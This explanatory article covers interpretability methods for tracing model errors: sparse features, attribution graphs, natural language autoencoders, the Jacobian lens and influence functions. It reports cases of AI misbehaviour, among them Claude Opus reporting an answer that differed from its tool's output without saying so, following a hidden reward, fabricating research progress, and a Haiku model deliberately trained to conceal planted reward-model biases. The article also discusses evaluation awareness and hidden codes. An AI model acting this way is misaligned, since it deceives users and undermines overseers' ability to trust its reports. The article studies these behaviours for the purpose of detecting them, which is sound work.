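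The same latent came top for both faults. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. The words most closely associated with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The web passages that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. An investigator who judged it by the web passages alone might well have passed over it as a feature for political commentary. (Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into sentences, are a newer attempt to make such descriptions less dependent on a few passages.)

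Since the study links one feature to both faults, a single repair might help with both. But a feature that makes every reply more extreme would probably worsen scores on many tests, including the two in this study. A grader could mark an inflammatory reply as misaligned in one test and as excessively agreeable in the other. It would help to know whether subtracting the feature makes the model handle these users well or only makes it blander. The study also doesn't identify which health examples strengthened the feature during fine-tuning. Methods such as Concept Influence, which connects concepts inside a model to its training data, might be able to.

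### Linking features across layers

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects features across layers in an **attribution graph**, which describes how a model arrived at one output token for one prompt. Unlike a ranked list of features, the graph shows how they interact.

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Researchers usually call the MLP's hidden units neurons. The Anthropic team trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' output using sparse features, each of which can write to every later layer. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. When the team replaced the MLPs in a small research model with a transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original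 on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, but a replacement that predicts a different token half the time isn't reliable enough to explain the original.

The team therefore makes a new version for each prompt. It adds an error term wherever the transcoder falls short, so that the stand-in matches the original model exactly. It also freezes attention, meaning that each token draws on the same earlier tokens as in the original run. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

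$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. If the activation is 2.0 and the connection strength is 0.3, the earlier feature contributes 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. If all contributions to the later feature add up to 1.5, this one is two fifths of the total.

In one example, the model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the last three words to features that promote its first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the team prunes them. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of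 thousands of connections, which is a lot for a person to read.

When a model gives a false link, such a graph could help separate two explanations that can't be told apart from the output alone. If the model blended two real pages, paths from features for both pages should lead to the address. If it had nothing to recall and completed a familiar pattern, most of the paths should start from features for the format of web addresses. Each graph covers a single token, so an engineer would need graphs for many false links before drawing a conclusion.

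Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the graph shows the word "National" having almost no influence on the answer, and the team suspects that the word mainly directs attention. An error caused by the model attending to the wrong part of a document could therefore be hard to find.

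In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) accept the same gap in return for a simpler calculation. They split the activations into one part for each input token and carry the parts through the network with attention and MLP activations frozen, so that the parts always add up to the original total. This lets them trace an internal feature back to the words that activated it. In one test, adding false statements to prompts reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on factual questions from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking the words that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthfulness brought accuracy back up to 59.2%. Results varied between models and tests. On another set of questions, an older masking method reached 68.4% accuracy with Qwen2 7B, compared with 64.9% for DePass.

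The stand-in may reach an answer by a different route from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original and seeing whether later features respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally match the predictions, with some deviations. Anthropic has released software that builds these graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so outside researchers can run the same checks.

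### From finding an error to repairing it

Research on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a behaviour, has mostly focused on things that models do well. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead look for components whose removal corrects a model's wrong answers. In one of their examples, a shopper gets 20% off a $100 string trimmer and a $200 leaf blower, and the model takes $20 off each when it should take $40 off the leaf blower.

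One method starts with questions that a model got wrong and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to correct each answer with as few changes as possible. It then adds an on-off switch to every row of the weight matrices in the model's MLPs. With the weights frozen, it trains the switches to make the corrected answers more likely while preserving answers that were already right. Next, the model generates its own answers with some rows switched off, and reinforcement learning favours switch settings that lead to correct ones. Finally, the method switches back on any row that doesn't need to be off for the repair to work.

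The researchers tested RESCUE on ten recurring mistakes in school mathematics, five each for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions for each mistake. Switching off 0.26–0.74% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. To check whether the choice of rows mattered, they ran the same optimisation starting from random sets of rows of the same size. For the four mistakes they checked, the random sets averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, while the circuits found by RESCUE reached 90% or more.

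The experiment doesn't show that the removed rows caused the mistakes, because the search accepts any set of removals that produces right answers, including one that compensates for a fault elsewhere. The scores also cover all 100 questions, most of which the search had used. In a stricter test with reworded questions and no further adjustment, the circuits raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 74.8% for Llama, but only from 9.8% to 24.8% for Qwen. Liu and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the circuits capture the underlying mistake. This seems right for Llama, but much of the repair for Qwen apparently depended on the original wording.

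RESCUE can also repair a model permanently by fine-tuning only the rows it has found. After it repaired a mixture of mistakes in Qwen, the model's score on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% after LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Llama's score rose from 73% to 77% with RESCUE but fell to 50% with LoRA. Changing only a few rows seems less likely to damage the rest of the model, which is valuable even if the account of what caused the mistakes is incomplete.

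On medical questions, the repair barely improved accuracy beyond the questions chosen for it. Accuracy on those questions rose from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama, but on the wider benchmark Qwen went from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%. A plausible reason is that many medical mistakes are separate gaps in knowledge, with no common fault to remove.

### What a dictionary can miss or invent

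A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, and the cause of an error may lie in the part it leaves out. Attribution graphs show this part as separate error nodes. If these nodes supply 40% of the input to a false link, the named features explain at most 60%. But an error node has no label and no inputs, so the trace stops there. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid part of the problem by measuring each direction in the model's full activations instead of in the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the dictionary has no direction for the relevant concept, though, they can find only directions that overlap with it.

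A feature can also look convincing but explain nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions, because the software had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance.

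With two million latents, some can easily match a fault by chance. If a latent unrelated to the fault is equally likely to score higher on the good or the bad reply in each pair, about 2,000 latents would score higher on the bad reply in all of ten pairs by luck. With 35 pairs, the chance that even one would do so is below one in ten thousand. But real latents don't behave like independent coin tosses, and a whole set of pairs may share some irrelevant difference, so controls are needed even with many pairs. The random latents in OpenAI's steering experiments and the random rows in RESCUE are such controls. Running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network would be another.

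### Does steering reveal a cause?

Strong steering can move activations into a range that the model never reaches on its own, and the resulting behaviour may come from a mechanism that played no part in the original error. For example, adding an "anger" direction will make many models produce angry text, but this doesn't prove that this direction caused the inaccurate health advice.

The best approach is to combine tests that fail in different ways. Attribution requires the feature to be unusually active in a prompt that led to a faulty reply, which rules out features that could cause the fault but were inactive. Subtracting the feature from the faulty model shows whether the fault depends on it. The "provocative" latent has support from attribution and from steering towards both faults, so it is a much more likely cause than a latent whose only support is that adding a large amount of it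 produces bad behaviour.

Removing a feature can also mislead. If the feature makes replies longer or livelier, removing it may reduce bad replies only because it reduces other behaviours as well. An experimenter can check for this by measuring those behaviours at the same time, and by testing several strengths to see whether a change within the feature's normal range is enough to affect the fault. If the fault appears only at ten times the feature's usual strength, the feature probably didn't cause it in ordinary use.

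### Single neurons instead of learned features

All of this assumes that a learned dictionary provides the right units. Researchers trained dictionaries mainly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this. The classic example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

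Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable, and easy to summarize in a few words. In one experiment, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token raised a Qwen model's loss by just 2.9%.

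Anthropic researchers reached a similar view by examining both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, so its output shows what the two inputs have in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

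The calculations earlier in this section work equally well for neurons, with the neuron's output in place of a dictionary direction. This avoids training a dictionary and the reconstruction error that comes with it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through those neurons. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, look for the neurons behind a fine-tuned model's new behaviour, including emergent misalignment, by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The neurons they chose steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled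 examples.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Stanford researcher Chris Potts, a co-author of *Matryoshka Attribution*, thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. The summary also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata, because most neurons could have a clear function even if people don't understand how thousands of them combine to produce a reply.

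The number of neurons involved is already a practical problem when tracing an error. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though most of them represent related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many per token because it has far more neurons.

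## Can a model's internal state be read in words?

Attribution ranks features or neurons by how much they contributed to a reply, but an investigator still has to work out what each one represents. This can take a very long time because thousands of neurons are active on every token. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that describe a model's activations in words, which an investigator can read before having any theory of the error.

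### Transluce's Monitor

In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released Monitor, one of the first such tools. It displayed the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and required a description of each one in advance. To produce these descriptions, Choi, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to describe neurons from passages that activate them strongly (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). On automated measures, the model's descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

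Monitor picked out the neurons that were most active in a conversation and grouped those with related descriptions. In its best-known example, Llama answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor found active clusters related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. These associations may explain the error, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the Transluce researchers suppressed these neurons, Llama answered correctly.

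A reader of Transluce's launch letter used its Monitor tool to investigate why Llama had answered that there are no "rs" in "berry". Monitor showed active clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. Suppressing those neurons changed Llama's answer to two.

Correcting an answer by suppressing neurons is weak evidence for an explanation when there are few possible answers. Llama can only choose between 9.8 and 9.11, so many changes to the network could correct a wrong answer. The explanation becomes convincing if suppressing the same neurons also corrects Llama's comparisons of other numbers, and if suppressing an equal number of random neurons does not correct its answers.

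Clusters also don't show how concepts relate. If a chatbot writes a false link while the clusters for "web address" and "doubt" are active, the engineer can't tell whether the model is uncertain about the address or is writing about somebody else's doubts. A description written as a sentence could distinguish the two cases.

### Turning activations into sentences

A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

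- The **verbalizer** receives a short prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation.
- The **reconstructor** sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation from it.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't grade the explanations directly. They grade the round trip instead. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation over a large body of text, the fraction of variance explained is

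$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the mean squared error is 0.5 when always outputting the average and 0.15 for the reconstructions, the score is 1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Both models are trained to reduce the same reconstruction error. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

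This procedure doesn't require the explanations to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next word, and the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from these lists. This stage brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its initial style. The researchers acknowledge that Opus's guesses introduce unknown biases into the explanations.

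A reconstruction with a score of 0.7 misses 30% of the variance, and the cause of an error could lie in that missing part, as with a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model might be unable to put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

The explanations became more informative during training. The researchers tested whether a reader could use them to answer questions about the original text or predict the model's behaviour, and results improved for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small. On classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

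### The misreported tool call

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately. The same prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons.

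A monitor that checks final answers would have passed this reply, because 491 is correct. A stricter monitor could flag the mismatch between the reply and the tool's output, but this wouldn't show what caused it. Opus might have miscopied a digit, deliberately misled the user about what the tool returned, or relied on its own answer. These causes need different fixes, and the last would be a serious fault whenever the tool was right and the model's arithmetic was wrong.

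The NLA explanations supported the last possibility. They suggested that Opus had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where Opus wrote the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

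They then checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was reading the problem, before any tool call. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the features for 91 had a stronger effect.

The graph is valuable because its method doesn't depend on the verbalizer's prose. It strongly supports the claim that Opus computed an answer early, but gives less support to the claim that Opus had no plan to deceive, which rests on where certain words appeared in the explanations. The graph's weights are also estimates. A direct test would be to suppress the early answer and check whether Opus then reported 492.

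### Finding a planted fault without its training data

The researchers had chosen the tool-call transcript because they already knew something was wrong with it. To test whether NLAs help in a wider search, they gave an automated investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a fault that other researchers had planted.

The fault came from a fictional scientific paper describing 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. Haiku was first trained on documents about this paper, then to act on 47 of the preferences while hiding that it was doing so. To succeed, the investigator, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the odd habits and also that Haiku had learned of them as documented flaws in reward models.

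Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's explanations across the reply and found one that attributed the habit to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

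This is an improvement on a hard task, but about six in seven investigations still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that an earlier version gave it too little credit. The change seems reasonable and applied to every tool, but it probably helped NLAs the most.

It is also unclear how much of the answer came from Haiku's activations. The researchers trained the NLA on generic text, but its two models started as copies of the faulty Haiku, so they had already learned the contents of the fictional paper. The verbalizer may have supplied some of the connection from its own memory. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the fault, but someone who wants to know what Haiku was computing when it added the chocolate can't assume the explanation describes that computation.

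The NLA gave no further benefit when the agent could search the pretraining documents. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of Haiku produced terms related to reward models, but NLAs trained about two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the individual habits.

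### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements, which researchers call **confabulations**. For a short poem about a carrot, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the poem. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

The second mistake is more typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to details that recur. In the tool-call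 case, this would mean trusting repeated references to an early answer more than a single sentence about deception.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) independently tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. Yet a language model given only the explanations could answer classification questions about the text with 79–86% accuracy and pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

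These results are compatible because a false statement can still carry information. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained three different real names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can correctly infer that the passage reveals somebody's real name, and perhaps that the surname ends in "ell".

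The test behind the 76–93% figure compares each claim with the text, so it could count a statement about what the model expects to come next as unsupported even if the model does expect it. The figure therefore doesn't show how often explanations misdescribe the model's state. But an explanation that gives a name the text contradicts is wrong about the input.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective causes the problem. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. If the reconstructor learns to associate "Ellzell" with activations for unusual surnames, the verbalizer can be rewarded for writing it even when the name is false.

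In principle, the reconstructor could still help catch false claims, because an investigator could delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried a related test on the NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The test replaces one claim $c$ in an explanation $z$ with a false alternative and measures how much the reconstruction score $r$ falls:

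$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z \text{ with } c \text{ changed})$$

For example, the altered version might replace "a trial in Madrid" with "a trial in Lisbon". Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims affected the score by more than a small threshold. The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends on the gist of the text and hardly at all on particular facts.

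The 2% figure is a lower bound because, in a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But separate probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the gist, so many of the facts may be absent from the activation. If so, the verbalizer cannot get them right, and its training does not reward it for leaving them out.

The two models could also develop a private code, which would be more worrying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the meaning seems to carry most of the information. However, these tests could miss a code made of ordinary false statements. If the verbalizer always writes "blue" when the activation encodes "red", a French translation will preserve the false colour, and the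 reconstructor can still decode it as red.

Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs, in small artificial settings where the true content was known. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, the false wording largely stopped helping reconstruction, while true claims remained useful. This suggests that testing explanations with an independently trained reconstructor is a better check, though it doesn't show that the Claude NLAs use such codes.

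Researchers also disagree about whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat as training continued. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. Neither found that better reconstruction made explanations more truthful, so a high reconstruction score is not a reason to trust a particular claim.

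Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy called Flow-NLA. Ordinary training rewards the reconstructor's best single guess, so useful information can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best guess does not improve. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the explanation. "Horizontal" then helps it choose between right and up when the noisy copy lies between them. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims. It can still reward false wording because, like ordinary training, it scores explanations by how well they predict activations.

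Dingeto's own remedy is instead to train the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a simple probe to read, so that an investigator can compare the verbalizer's claims with the probe's results. In a small language model, this training raised how often a probe ranked a true claim above a false one from 82% to 96%. The remedy covers only facts chosen in advance, so it loses some of the advantage of an open-ended reading.

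### Can anyone check a claim about what the model believes?

An investigator can check an invented quotation against the source text, but has no such text for checking a claim that the model suspects a trick or knows its answer is wrong. Themes and repeated claims are more reliable, but this has been shown only for statements about the input, not for statements about the model's beliefs. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible belief from an activation that doesn't contain one.

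Researchers can still test the readings by changing the circumstances and checking whether the readings change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if any explanation indicated awareness. According to Anthropic, they flagged replies on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards or away from representations of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction.

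These results are good evidence that the readings track something related to testing. They don't show that Opus believed it was in a test 26% of the time, and the researchers say the rates are useful only for comparisons. The choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary, and in one scenario it missed much of the awareness that the model expressed openly in its reply.

Editing an explanation allows a more direct test. In one experiment, the system prompt told Opus that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the explanation at the end of the reward rule and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that point. Opus then chose odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation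 had less effect.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that an explanation can capture a belief that affects behaviour, because the edit changed the description of the reward but contained no request for an odd number. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, steering changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

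### The Jacobian lens

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an investigator has to choose which ones to read.

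In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a cheaper method, the **Jacobian lens**, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It produces a list of words instead of sentences. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

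$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if the model never says them in this conversation.

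Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether these words play a part in the model's reasoning. When Claude had to say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The lens has also helped diagnose a puzzling reply from Claude Opus 4.5. When the model searched for recent interpretability research, an auditing agent returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus ignored the results and made up research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" on the search results, which suggests that Opus had recognised them as a prompt injection, text meant to manipulate a model that reads it. That would explain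 why Opus left the results out, but not why it made up research progress. From the output alone, Opus might seem to have been covering up bad news about its developer.

In a case much like the misreported tool call, the lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool and "secret" just after the wrong result arrived. "Hiding" appeared before there was anything to hide, and the researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" may have the same origin. The two words therefore may not indicate an early plan to deceive, and the NLA explanations did not show one.

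The researchers also compared the lens with an NLA by giving each to an automated investigator, which assessed 18 claims about six transcripts. The investigator did about equally well with either tool on four transcripts, including the misreported tool call and a case in which Opus repeatedly worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48. It did much worse with the lens on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 with the NLA when Opus gave even numbers for a reward, and 6.0 against 9.9 when Opus answered an English message in Russian. But the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, so where the tools disagree, the lens may have missed something or the NLA's account may be wrong.

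*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, recommends the lens for generating hypotheses but considers it less useful for confirming them. It says that some false positives are likely and that the lens can only show single-token concepts. A commenter on the review tested the lens on a model trained to follow hints without admitting it. The lens showed no sign of hidden behaviour in control cases that had none. As a detector, it scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple word-frequency method, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

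## Which training examples are responsible for an error?

**Training data attribution** tries to measure how much each training example contributed to a model's error. A description of the model's activations may explain what it computed when it made the mistake, but not which examples led it to do so. A word search of the data isn't enough either. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but didn't measure how much they contributed to the habit.

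The ideal experiment is to remove one example, train the model again in the same way, and check whether the error remains. If $f(S)$ is the behaviour measure for a model trained on the dataset $S$, the **leave-one-out effect** of an example $z$ is

$$f(S \text{ without } z) - f(S)$$

Nobody can run this experiment for every example in a large dataset. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages, so the experiment would take 365 million training runs. Even at one hour each, far less than a model of that size needs, the runs would take more than 40,000 years.

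Removing examples one at a time can also miss the cause, just as it can with redundant features. If two pages contain the same false web address and either alone would teach it to the model, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bergson* that an exact solution, the Shapley value, would require a training run for every possible subset of the data. That is over a million runs for just 20 examples. Practical methods estimate each example's effect separately and assume that the effects add up, which is wrong for the two pages.

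The initial weights and the order of the training data are also random, so a model retrained without an example can differ for reasons unrelated to that example. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore distinguish how one particular model would have behaved without an example from how newly trained models would behave on average. An engineer explaining why a user received a false link needs to know about the model that produced it, but the average is more relevant to deciding what to leave out of the next model's training data.

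### The influence function

In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians developed a shortcut for estimating how a model would change if an example were left out of its training data. They calculated how the trained model would shift if the example counted very slightly more, and extrapolated from the result.

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ for a model with weights $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples minimises the average loss, $R(\theta)$, and ends at the weights $\hat\theta$. At this minimum the gradient of $R$ is zero, because the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. The minimum moves to $\hat\theta + \Delta$, where the gradient of the new total must again be zero:

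$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

For a small shift, the gradient of $R$ changes from zero to about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the **Hessian**, a table that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight moves. The gradient for $z$ hardly changes, so

$$H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

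The behaviour measure $f$ changes by its own gradient times this shift. In the average, each example has a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$:

$$\text{effect of removing } z \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss on a training example, $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, measures how sensitive that loss is to each weight. It is large when the model fits the example badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples can have a lot of influence.

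The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts this pull into a shift in the weights. A small shift is enough to balance the pull in directions where the average loss curves steeply. The weights move much further in nearly flat directions because the rest of the data does little to hold them in place. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pull moves the weights 100 times as far in the flatter direction.

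The query is the prompt and reply under investigation. Its gradient, $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$, measures how much the behaviour depends on each weight. A training example may have moved some weights a long way without affecting the error, if the error doesn't depend on those weights.

The formula works for any training example that has a loss. For preference data, $z$ is a pair of replies and $L$ is the DPO loss.

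### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, and learns it from ten data points with an average of 4. One of them is a faulty 9. The loss on a point $z$ is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so the average loss is lowest at $\hat\theta = 4$. The true value for the query is 3, so its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(4 - 3)^2 = 0.5$.

The gradient for the faulty point is $4 - 9 = -5$. The Hessian is 1, because the slope of each point's loss rises by 1 for every unit of $\theta$. The gradient of the query loss is $4 - 3 = 1$. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 9 will change the query loss by

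$$\frac{1}{10} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-5) = -0.50$$

This would eliminate the error, but retraining gives a smaller improvement. The other nine points sum to 31, so their average is about 3.44, and the query loss becomes $\frac{1}{2}(0.44)^2 \approx 0.10$. The actual change is about -0.40.

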